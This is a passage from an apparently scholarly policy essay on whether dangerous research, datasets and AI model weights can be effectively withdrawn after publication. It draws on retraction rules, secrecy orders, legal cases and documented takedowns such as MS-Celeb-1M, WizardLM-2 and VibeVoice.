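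Elsevier and Cambridge University Press both use broader wording. Cambridge may remove an article that "might pose a serious health risk to the general public". An editor could read either publisher's rule as covering a method for making a pathogen more contagious, but neither rule would easily cover a software attack or a technique for training AI models, because the harm might have nothing to do with health.

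Guidelines on retraction give such an editor little help. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, issued the third version of its guidelines in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that editors who are convinced an article is seriously flawed, misleading or otherwise unreliable should publish a notice as soon as possible, without waiting for uncooperative authors. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes the ultimate goal as a credible and reliable literature, a goal that a dangerous paper with correct results already meets.

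In the previous version of its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), COPE asked journals to make retraction notices free to all readers and to state the reason. The journal platform JAMS, in its *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, advises leaving retracted articles online and removing the full text only in extremely limited cases, including a serious health risk. Even then, JAMS wants the notice to explain the removal. Readers who relied on a wrong result need that explanation, but if the result is dangerous, it could also help someone who is looking for it.

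Publishers' removals also lack the time limit that the argument from delay requires. Under the US order, officials who classify information must normally set a date or event for its release, usually within ten years and at most twenty-five. Exceptions include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Elsevier's policy sets no date for reconsidering a removed article, even if a defence later makes it harmless.

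### Preprints and sequence records

Removing the journal article does little if the preprint is still online. SSRN, a preprint server that works with Elsevier, reserves the right to withdraw a paper when the journal retracts or withdraws the corresponding article. Under the *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy* (2024), it then deletes the PDF and the abstract and leaves a notice that links to the journal's notice. After an Elsevier retraction, a reader loses the preprint but can follow the link to the journal's version, which is still readable.

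Authors can withdraw a paper from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, but this only adds a new version with a notice in place of the text. Readers can normally still open earlier versions from the paper's page. This makes sense when a mathematician has found a gap in a proof, since colleagues can still check what the proof claimed. When a hazardous paper is withdrawn, readers need about one extra click to reach the text, and they can see from the notice that it was withdrawn.

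The custodians of genetic sequence databases have more control. Researchers deposit sequences in GenBank, the US database, which exchanges records with partner databases in Europe and Japan. Each record has an accession number, which authors print in their papers. Staff can suppress a record, which removes it from ordinary searches but leaves it available to anyone who enters the number. They can also withdraw a record so that the number no longer brings up the sequence.

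Suppressing a sequence record mostly stops people who are browsing the database. Anyone who has the paper can still copy the accession number from it and retrieve the sequence in a minute. Full withdrawal prevents this too, and could make a real difference if hardly anyone had downloaded the data. Neither step removes copies saved by laboratories or other databases.

### Few copies or a willing custodian

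All these rules work best when few copies exist or when the people holding them are willing to help. The US test makes this an explicit condition, so officials who follow it will turn down most cases where the information has already spread. Publishers and repositories can act no matter how many copies exist elsewhere, but only on the copies they control.

In the invented example, the authors recognise the danger on day 30. They are at a university, so the reclassification test probably doesn't apply unless they did the work for the government. If it did apply, the early downloads would make it very hard to pass. The journal might agree to remove the article on health grounds, and a sequence database might withdraw the data. But if the preprint is on arXiv, its first version would normally stay readable. The eleven programmers who copied the code would also each have to agree to delete it.

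One custodian who refuses to act can undo much of what the others achieved, because a new reader needs only one surviving copy. Managed access has the same weakness if an open copy survives. If a model's weights have been released openly, the developer may have no custodian to ask to restrict them.

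## The view that published research should stay open

People who want published research to stay open argue that restricting a paper after publication would stop defenders as well as attackers. A vaccine developer or a bank's security team may need the same paper as someone who wants to misuse it, and may not have saved a copy before it disappeared. Supporters of openness also worry that nobody can check a scientific record with pieces missing, and that anyone with the power to withdraw dangerous research could use it to withdraw research that is merely embarrassing.

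### What defenders and checkers lose

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared misuse. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for more openness, because researchers need the tools to expose misuse and guard against it. A University of Washington team reasoned similarly when it published Grover, a model it had designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe both as cases of AI researchers borrowing arguments from computer security.

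The loss to defenders fits into the formula for recall. With friction alone, recall was *q* × *f*: new readers' share of the harm, times the part of it that friction averts. Let *d* be the extra harm that follows because defenders lose access, as a share of the harm to expect with no restriction. Then

recall = (*q* × *f*) − *d*.

In the earlier example where a few determined readers caused most of the harm, friction gave a recall of 20 percent. If the loss to defenders adds 25 percent, recall falls to minus 5 percent, and it would have been better to leave the work open.

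Nobody has good figures for how much a restriction hinders defenders. The effect is probably small when the defenders are a few known groups, since they can ask the authors for a copy. It is larger when nobody can say in advance who the defenders are, as with a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. Restriction also affects defenders and attackers unequally, because a university laboratory will often respect a withdrawal and do without the paper, while a determined attacker will look for another copy.

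Removing a paper also harms other scientists, because later studies that relied on it become harder to check. Even people who favour more control accept that openness helps science. The law professor Gorman, in *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy*, agreed in 2006 that science advances fastest when any interested person can see the findings and repeat the work. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see some of what AI laboratories are doing, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable.

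### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Whether defenders need a piece of research more than attackers do depends on the field. Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, tried to identify the factors involved. Their paper is theoretical, with examples but no data on attacks. It also leaves out all benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

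How much publication helps attackers depends largely on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another. It also depends on whether they can use the knowledge. They have to notice the research and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or know-how that papers don't supply. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, since the design of a detector shows how to evade it.

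The people who gain most from a publication are those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to find it for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe say these people are in a "Goldilocks zone". Within that zone, code matters most to the less skilled, because an expert could rebuild it from the paper, and a trained model's weights matter most to people who can't afford to train one.

How much defenders gain from publication depends on the same factors and on several more. A warning helps a lot if it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses, but little if the way to misuse a technology is already obvious. Publication may also bring in more people to work on a solution, which helps only if a solution exists and is cheap enough to be widely used.

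| Question | Software flaws | AI misuse, as Shevlane and Dafoe expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Probably, since finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Some states might, but many weaker groups would not |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw completely | Less often, because the attack may exploit ordinary social habits |
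| Can the defence spread? | Yes, through automatic updates or a change to one website | Slowly, if many people have to change how they behave |

These answers explain why security researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to prepare a patch. Exceptions include flaws in components that often stay unpatched, because publishing these helps attackers for much longer. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), dozens of products shipped with one such component, JBoss, often in a version that nobody had patched or could patch.

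The norm also works poorly in other fields. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a centrifuge design helps someone make bomb fuel but doesn't help anyone defend against a bomb.

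Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws because AI can imitate people. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's reliance on voices to recognise each other, which is useful and which no software update can remove. Telling the public to trust less of what it hears or reads may also lead people to stop believing true things.

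Automatic detection might help, but attackers can adapt to it. When Grover's makers used their detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of the new articles. Detecting fake voices might also mean monitoring everyone's calls. When the defenders are large technology companies, publication helps them less because they employ enough AI researchers to make many of the discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

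They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon release the same thing. They argued that a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow, since otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. This advice is sensible before release but doesn't apply to restricting a paper after publication. Someone deciding whether to take a paper down has to take into account the copies and rival papers that already exist, because no rule for the field will remove them.

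*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging an open AI model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology such as web search. The paper found that research at the time was not good enough to establish that risk. This weakens any confident claim that releasing a model does net harm, but it doesn't show that release is safe, and models have become much more capable since.

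Timing also matters, though the 2020 framework barely covers it. Once a patch has reached almost everyone, leaving the flaw's description online does little harm and helps teach future defenders. If no defence is expected soon, the description may keep helping attackers for years.

### The decision to leave pathogen genomes public

After the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether the country should restrict public access to genome data on dangerous microbes. Its report, *Seeking Security* (2004), recommended that access remain rapid and unrestricted. The committee reasoned that researchers use this data to develop vaccines, drugs and tests, and that it would be very hard to say which sequences were dangerous enough to hold back. It also doubted that the United States could achieve much alone, because scientists and databases in other countries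 had the data too.

That last reason is particularly relevant to restricting research after publication. Because GenBank shares its records with foreign partners, an American order to withdraw a sequence would have left copies abroad unless the partners agreed to remove theirs too.

Gorman cited the report in 2006 among writings that he thought idealized open science. He pointed out that science already coexists with secrecy in classified laboratories, export controls and research that companies keep private for profit. He also argued that controlling information is a logical extension of the physical controls on dangerous microbes, which few scientists had opposed. But a laboratory can lock up and track a vial, which it can't do with a sequence that people have downloaded.

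In 2005 scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and rebuilt the virus itself. The risk seemed acceptable partly because Americans had some immunity, a good public health system and stocks of vaccine that appeared to work. People in many poorer countries had less of all three, and Gorman's more troubling objection was that the United States should have counted the danger to them. This is a strong argument about how to decide on publication, but it gives less reason to think that withdrawing the genome afterwards would have protected anyone.

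The committee's conclusion may also be out of date. Synthetic DNA is much cheaper than it was in 2004, so it is easier to make a working virus from a published sequence, and in 2026 researchers proposed controls on some kinds of biological data. The argument that the data does little harm has weakened more than the argument that existing copies cannot be recalled.

### A power that people could misuse

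People with the power to remove dangerous papers must be trusted not to remove others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit, warned of information suppression "under the guise of best practices" in a 2020 report that drew on two workshops, even though it wanted stricter publication norms.

The institute feared a conflict of interest when research reveals a risk in an AI model and the platform that would publish it has ties to the model's investors. The investors could call for a delayed or limited release, supposedly for safety, and so hide the finding without being held liable for censorship. The institute also feared that reviewers would exaggerate the dangers of work by researchers from marginalised groups, and that people would then recreate the suppressed systems out of sight and without proper controls.

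The report offered no documented case of either kind of abuse in AI, so this part of it is a warning about incentives. Some better evidence comes from governments. In 1971, the US government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, a federal judge (Warren, 1979) later wrote that the Supreme Court agreed the government had given no cogent reason why publication affected national security, beyond some possible embarrassment. Auditors also found in 2006 that US agencies had wrongly withdrawn some records from public archives.

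To limit abuse, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed that anyone who flags a published paper should have to justify doing so in detail, and that researchers should be able to appeal to a second committee. It also wanted publishers to keep a public list of the papers they reject, with the reasons. The list would make discrimination easier to spot, but it would also help anyone who wants to do harm find the papers that really are dangerous. Hearing appeals in confidence avoids that problem, though outsiders then have to trust the committee.

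### What US law protects

US law gives published information a good deal of protection, mostly against the government. The Export Administration Regulations, which control commercial exports, can stop applying to unclassified information once it is published, meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. This gives authors a reason to release work to everyone, because a paper shown only to vetted readers may not qualify as published.

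Officials have sometimes invoked export law before publication. In the late 1970s an employee of the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate that law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Other governments can be stricter. In 2012 the Dutch authorities required a virologist to get an export licence before sending a paper on H5N1 bird flu to a journal. Gorman wanted the American rules changed so that officials would be told about research on dangerous pathogens and could vet it.

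Under the First Amendment, American courts apply a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, which are orders that forbid someone to publish. In *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, Kraemer and Gostin concluded that legally censoring scientific journals would usually be unconstitutional without a compelling state interest. They thought courts should ask whether the information poses a genuine security risk and whether the government has chosen the least restrictive way to deal with it. The government's position is clearest when it has properly classified the research.

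The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop authors or publishers from withdrawing a paper themselves. Officials may also ask them to withdraw or redact one. When the US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to redact two papers on H5N1, Kraemer and Gostin saw no constitutional violation, because the board had only made a request.

### The *Progressive* case

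In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine, to stop it from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled it from public sources, and the magazine argued that any diligent person could do the same. The government replied that part of the article had never been published, and that facts from public sources could become dangerous when combined. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. That wording covers even information a private citizen works out without seeing a secret document.

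Warren began with the presumption against prior restraint but sided with the government. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the design concepts in the article were not in the public literature, and Warren, after reading the evidence, could not find them there either. Even for the parts that were public, he thought Morland's skill in choosing and connecting them mattered. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, though this did not make the answer available to everyone.

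Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb, because that takes a large industry and a team of scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work. His reasoning is close to the argument from friction, applied to a work that was only partly public.

The judge based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might result in nuclear war. He therefore granted a preliminary injunction, which as far as he knew was the first of its kind in American history. One weakness in his reasoning is that he never estimated how likely the article was to make a difference. Without that estimate, a sufficiently terrible outcome will outweigh the right to publish almost anything.

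The magazine's experts thought the difference would be small. An affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive* noted that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and suggested that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents and ordinary reasoning. While the magazine's appeal was pending, others published similar information, which supported the experts' view, and the government dropped the case as moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, records only that the court dismissed the appeal. Morland's article came out in the November issue, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*.

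No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the case is weak authority for either side. But it gives some idea of how long an injunction can last when other people can work out the same facts. This one lasted about six months and concerned an article the magazine hadn't yet printed.

### A secrecy order on a scheme already presented

The government can also restrict private research through the patent system. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order on a patent application if a defence agency asks for one. The office can do little more than point out that the inventors have already published.

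In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, three scientists at Israel's Weizmann Institute, devised a way for someone to prove their identity without revealing any secret information. The person sends a number based on a random choice, the checker replies with a random challenge, and the person uses a secret to answer it. An impostor might guess right once but will almost certainly fail over many rounds, and an eavesdropper learns nothing that would help them impersonate the person later. The inventors had smart cards and passports in mind.

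Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives the fullest account of what followed. The three applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986 and spent that summer giving talks about the research in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at two conferences in California. On 20 July, Trachtman posted a message titled *Efficient identification and signature schemes* (1986) on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. It explained how to get a related paper by post and named the secretary to write to.

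On 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The inventors had to warn every American they had told about the work that passing it on without permission could bring two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. They also had to give the office the names of all the foreigners who knew about it. Shamir had submitted a paper to a conference in New York, and he told the organisers that they now had to destroy their copies. The inventors could not fully comply with the order because they had no list of everyone who had heard talks on the work.

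Scientists at Bell Labs and elsewhere telephoned people they knew, some of them at the NSA, and a *New York Times* reporter started asking questions. Within two days the government had rescinded the order, though Shamir received no official notice for another month and a half. He gave his talk in New York on 26 May to about three hundred computer scientists. Meanwhile Outerbridge (1987), a reader in Toronto, had used *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* to repost a news story about the affair and encourage others to request the paper as a future collector's item.

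Officially, the government lifted the order because the inventors were not American. Defence Department spokesmen said the Army would not have asked for it if its evaluators had known that or known that the work was already public. Shamir and others believed that the NSA had intervened, which the agency would not confirm. Landau suggests that the NSA had reason to protect its relationship with researchers, who had been voluntarily sending it their cryptography papers before publication since the early 1980s. By 1988 it had received more than five hundred papers and asked for changes in only a few. A clumsy order on work that was already widely known could have ended that cooperation.

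An earlier order ended in much the same way. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin applied in 1977 to patent a device that protected computers from intruders, and received a secrecy order at the NSA's request. After his chancellor protested and the press took up the story, the government rescinded the order in June 1978 (National Academies, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, 1982). Davida thought companies' exposure to electronic spying threatened national security more than open research on codes did. Both his device and the Israeli scheme were mainly useful to defenders, so keeping them secret would have left banks and businesses easier to attack.

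In both cases the inventors got their work back because influential people complained. The patent law did not automatically exempt research that was already public, and inventors with fewer connections could not count on the same help. Landau put the number of new secrecy orders at about 350 a year and said about 50 of them led to a request for some relief. A Patent Office lawyer quoted in the story that Outerbridge reposted gave a lower figure of about 150 orders from 125,000 applications in the previous year.

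## How much of a published work can be recalled

Like the Weizmann inventors, people who withdraw a publication today rarely know everyone who has it. Researchers have now counted some of the copies that remain after an owner takes a work down, but most of the works they studied were unethical or wrong rather than dangerous, so the counts are only indirect evidence about hazardous research.

### Derived copies outlive the original

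*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) gives the most thorough count of what remains after a published work is withdrawn. It covers two datasets for training AI systems to recognise people. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of face images, and DukeMTMC consisted of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. Their creators took both down in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the data and how others were using it.

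About 1,400 papers cited each dataset or something derived from it. The researchers sampled roughly a fifth of these papers and recorded which data each had used. They also searched for surviving copies.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
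| Uses in papers from 2020, within the sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, papers published in 2020 used the two datasets roughly 275 and 370 times. Peng and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative.

The original DukeMTMC dataset seems to have disappeared from the web, yet researchers used its data more often than they used MS-Celeb-1M. They mostly worked with derived versions, such as a set of cropped images for recognising the same person in different footage. Somebody had made that set from the original annotations, apparently by an entirely automatic process. An owner who tracks down every copy of the original file can therefore still miss most of what people are using.

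Dataset owners would also struggle to list the derivatives. Peng and colleagues knew of no systematic way to find them. None of the 38 datasets whose management they examined had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers included information on where to get the data.

Taking down the MS-Celeb-1M website also removed the dataset's licence, which Microsoft had published there and which prohibited anyone from redistributing the data or its derivatives. Someone who later came across a copy had no official page to check for restrictions on sharing it. Microsoft told a reporter only that "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research-ethics guidelines, though not through an official channel. Many of the people who kept using the data may not have known that anything was wrong with it.

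Some researchers knowingly used withdrawn data. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London was still offering, because informing the debate about how such data is collected required testing a realistic model. A complete recall would have stopped this study too.

These figures probably overstate how much ordinary researchers would keep using a dataset that was withdrawn because it was dangerous, since its owner would presumably ask them to stop and many would agree. The figures are much weaker evidence about people who want to do harm, whom Peng and colleagues explicitly left out of their recommendations.

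The study also can't show how much withdrawing the datasets reduced their use, because that would require an estimate of how many papers would have used them if the owners had left them up. Use may since have declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that four projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But the two searches may have used different methods, and researchers move on from old datasets anyway.

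### Public copies and private ones

Ordinary papers seem to spread less than popular datasets. In *The persistence of error*, Davis (2012) searched the internet for copies of 1,779 retracted articles outside the publishers' own sites. He found 321 public copies of 289 articles, and none of the rest, about five in six.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a paper late, because a publisher who removed one of those articles would have closed the only public source that Davis could find. PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical papers, held 138 of the 321 copies, so its cooperation could have removed another 43 percent of them. The rest would have been harder to remove. Davis found 94 copies on personal, laboratory and departmental sites, and 24 on commercial sites that used them to promote a health product or treatment and so had a reason to keep them online.

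Private copies are a bigger problem. Davis also searched Mendeley, a program for organising references, and found records of 1,340 of the articles, each in the libraries of 3.4 users on average. A record may contain only the title and authors, so this isn't a count of saved papers. But some of those users surely had the full text, and so did many people who don't use Mendeley.

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Secret Life of Retracted Articles* (2012), Davis blamed inertia more than defiance. Authors have little incentive to replace a file they uploaded years ago, and most university repositories have no good way to remove or update what they hold. Only 16 of the public copies included a retraction statement, according to the journal's *Correction* (2012). If so few copies carry a retraction statement, a request to delete a hazardous paper would probably get few copies removed either, unless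 someone wrote to each site.

Davis's result may make recall look easier than it is, because journals usually leave retracted articles online and readers have little reason to post their own copies. *Visibility of retractions* found that journals had deleted 42 of 233 retracted articles, or 18 percent, from their websites. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found 115 of 120 still available through Google Scholar, though some may have been behind a paywall. If a publisher removed a paper that people wanted, more readers might post copies elsewhere. Davis's search is also about fifteen years old.

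*Continued use of retracted papers* notes that papers can still be cited more than ten years after they are retracted. Citations are a weak guide to recall, however, because a retraction discredits a paper without hiding it.

### Deleted from the index, kept in storage

An archive that withdraws data may not have deleted its own copies. The Sequence Read Archive, run by the US National Institutes of Health, stores raw genetic sequencing data. In March 2020, researchers at Wuhan University deposited partial sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, and in June the archive withdrew them at the researchers' request. The archive holds more than 13 million sequencing runs, too many for its staff to verify the reason for every withdrawal request.

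In *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data Sheds More Light*, Bloom (2021) describes finding a paper that listed all the archive's deep sequencing data for the virus as of 30 March 2020. Of the 282 entries, 241 belonged to a project he had never heard of. When he searched the archive for them, he learned that it had removed them. But the archive had also begun storing its data with commercial cloud providers, and Bloom guessed that the deleted files might still be there. He worked out where they should be and downloaded 97 of the 99 he wanted. After he posted a preprint, three people sent him data for the other two, which someone had downloaded before the deletion.

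All 99 deleted files survived, nearly all of them in the archive's own cloud storage. To withdraw a dangerous sequence, a custodian would have to delete it from backups and mirrors as well as the public index. Such deletion may be inconsistent at present, since Bloom found that other deleted files were only sometimes still in the cloud.

The deletion nevertheless worked very well for about a year. The Wuhan group had listed the mutations in a published paper, but it appeared in a chemistry journal and virologists seem to have overlooked it. Bloom's conclusion that in practice nobody knew the sequences existed is therefore only slightly too strong. The data stayed obscure until Bloom happened on a clue and had the specialist skill to follow it. Once he published his account, anyone could get the files.

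Nobody withdrew these sequences because they were dangerous. Bloom recounts two incompatible explanations for the withdrawal in his later reply to critics, *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree*. The Wuhan researchers told the archive that they were updating the data and had submitted it to another website, while the Chinese government later blamed a journal's copy-editing error. In *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data*, Débarre and Hensel (2025) dispute Bloom's inferences about the start of the pandemic, but not that he recovered the files.

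### Model weights that Microsoft pulled

Owners of AI models have been less successful at recalling them, even when they acted quickly. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing released WizardLM-2, a family of three open-weight language models. Microsoft said the largest was the best open model in its internal tests on highly complex tasks. It took all three models down within hours.

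Microsoft took the model down because the team had missed a test before releasing it. The company requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before release, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new process, and had forgotten the toxicity test, which checks for abusive or other harmful output.

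Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM-2 model within a few hours of releasing it, but copies stayed online. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OctoAI, a commercial host, also kept a copy. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published after the withdrawal, invited customers to try the model on its service and gave results from the kind of test that Microsoft had skipped.

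Microsoft hadn't identified any particular danger in WizardLM-2, so hosts had little reason to refuse copies of it. Hosts might have cooperated if Microsoft had shown that the model could help someone attack a power station, but that would not have recovered the copies people had already downloaded.

The second case involved actual misuse. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) is the project page for a program that turns text into up to 90 minutes of realistic speech with up to four speakers. The company released the program on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using it in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose, but it did not describe those uses.

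In the first version of that notice, Microsoft (2025) promised to keep the page disabled until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". Microsoft could never have met that condition for copies on other people's computers, and the later version leaves it out. Users had put up a backup by 4 September, ten days after the release. Since Microsoft abandoned the original code, the people who maintain the backup have made it possible to train the program further on a new voice.

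Microsoft's withdrawal was also incomplete. *VibeVoice 1.5B*, a copied description of the model, lists the larger version's weights as disabled, although a user had re-uploaded them. Microsoft's page still linked to the smaller version's weights in 2026. In December 2025 the company released another speech model from the same family, so it probably wanted to discourage careless use of one tool more than to withdraw the technology.

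WizardLM-2 was online for hours and VibeVoice for about eleven days, and users kept copies of both. Most of Davis's articles had been available for years, yet he could find no posted copies of them. Demand in the first days therefore probably matters more than how long a work stays up. Developers announce open models to people who want to download and run them, so within hours a popular release may be impossible to recall.

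### What a trained model keeps

Someone may no longer need a withdrawn work if an AI model has been trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 of which still offered them. A person who downloads one of these models can recognise faces, or adapt the model to a related task, without having the photographs. Of the 21 repositories, 18 used licences that permitted commercial use, even though Microsoft had limited the dataset to non-commercial research. Deleting the dataset still gives the people in it some privacy, because the photographs can't normally be recovered from the models. But with dual-use research the ability is often what matters most, and deleting the dataset doesn't remove it from the models.

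Language models create a similar problem for text. A company may keep training new models on a saved copy of a withdrawn paper for years. A model will rarely repeat a document word for word if the document appeared only once in its training data, but it may still learn the substance, especially if news stories and later papers explain the same result. A user could then get the method by asking a question, without knowing the paper existed.

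Developers can filter a document out of their training data, or they can try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Filtering is more dependable, because a model can't learn from a document that isn't in its training data, but it only helps with models that haven't been trained yet. Software can easily find exact copies of a known paper but may miss a summary in different words.

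Unlearning adjusts a model's weights so that it stops giving certain answers. This often suppresses the knowledge without fully erasing it, and someone who has the weights can sometimes restore it with a modest amount of further training. Unlearning is therefore a weak remedy for open models, but it may be more effective on a hosted service, where users can't alter the weights.

Both methods suit broad subjects, such as dangerous virology, better than single papers. If a developer removes one paper but leaves the rest of its field, a capable model might work out the missing technique from related research. A filtered model can also read a surviving copy if a user pastes it in or the model finds it through a web search. Filtering therefore makes late restriction more useful only if copies on the open web also become hard to find.

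### When other sources would do

Even removing every copy of a work would achieve little if people could get the same information elsewhere. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies took maps and other geographic data off their websites in case terrorists used them. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study for the government's mapping and imagery agency, the research organisation RAND examined whether public data of this kind gave attackers information they could not get elsewhere.

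RAND's analysts first worked through imagined attacks on targets in the United States to see what information each would require. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 datasets that looked especially likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. They judged how useful each dataset would be to an attacker and whether the same information was available elsewhere, drawing on more than 300 sources outside the federal government.

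Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets, at most 37, looked useful to an attacker, and at most six of those, fewer than 1 percent of the total, also looked unique. The analysts found none that an attacker would need.

This is partly because attackers can adapt. They can visit many sites or watch them from a distance. If they can't learn enough about one target, they can choose another or use a different weapon. RAND found that public sources had plenty of information for locating a target but few up-to-date details for planning an attack, such as a building's internal layout. It advised agencies to look more closely at any public source that had such details.

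In *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, written for an advocacy group, Moulton (2004) took the study as evidence that the removals had been unnecessary and unproductive. RAND's analysts were more careful, writing that they could not rule out that the federal data gave attackers some special benefit. In a separate brief, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, they also left open the possibility that someone might exploit existing or future sources. Agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected the few datasets that looked both useful and unique, so they seem to have restricted the right ones, even if they also removed a good deal of harmless material.

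The study relied on analysts' judgement, and nobody tested whether a person planning an attack would have reached the same conclusions. Its percentages also don't apply to scientific research. Anyone can see where a bridge is, but a paper describing a new laboratory method may be the only source for it on the day it appears. Other sources accumulate later as other groups repeat the work and write reviews of it. Withdrawing a paper therefore probably becomes less useful over time, even if nobody copies it.

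In the formula for recall, *f* is the share of the expected harm from new readers that a restriction prevents. If those readers could do 70 percent of that harm with information from elsewhere, *f* can't exceed 30 percent, even if the owner destroys every copy. An owner would do well to spend an afternoon checking what information is available elsewhere before spending weeks tracking down copies.

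### Counting copies and counting finders

People who disagree about whether withdrawal works often judge it by different measures. Those who think publication is final consider the probability that no copy survives, while those who favour restricting work after publication care more about the share of would-be users who still find a copy.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A group withdraws a program after 60 people have downloaded it, and asks all of them to delete it. Each does so with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The probability that no copy survives is

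0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2 percent. On average six copies remain. Suppose that five are on private computers and one is on an obscure personal web page.

Over the next year 200 people look for the program, all of whom would have found it on the original site. After the withdrawal, 150 of them try one search and give up. Another 40 spend an evening looking, and ten of those find the web page. The last ten keep looking for weeks, and all find a copy. The withdrawal has reduced the share who find the program from 100 percent to 10 percent, although the group had almost no chance of eliminating it.

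The probability that no copy survives stops being informative once more than a few dozen people have a work. If 600 people had downloaded the program instead of 60, that probability would have been even closer to zero, but the 200 searchers might have had no more success. If one of the 60 had uploaded the program to a popular site under its original name, however, nearly all the searchers would have found it. That is roughly what happened to WizardLM-2. At the other extreme, the Wuhan sequence files survived, but hardly anyone found them for a year.

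The share of people who find a copy still doesn't fully measure recall, because the ten most persistent searchers may be the ones who would do the most harm. That share is also harder to measure than the number of surviving copies. Peng and colleagues counted papers that had used the withdrawn data, and Davis counted copies, but neither study counted people who looked and gave up. An owner could get a rough figure by asking a few volunteers to spend an hour looking for the work, knowing only what a stranger would know. The test would probably underestimate what a determined attacker could find, but it would show whether a copy was still easy to find online.

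## Whether withdrawing a work draws attention to it

An owner who removes the easy ways to find a work reduces the number of people who do, unless the withdrawal prompts more people to search for it. A sentence deleted from a famous report on the atomic bomb shows how hard it can be to tell whether a withdrawal has had that effect.

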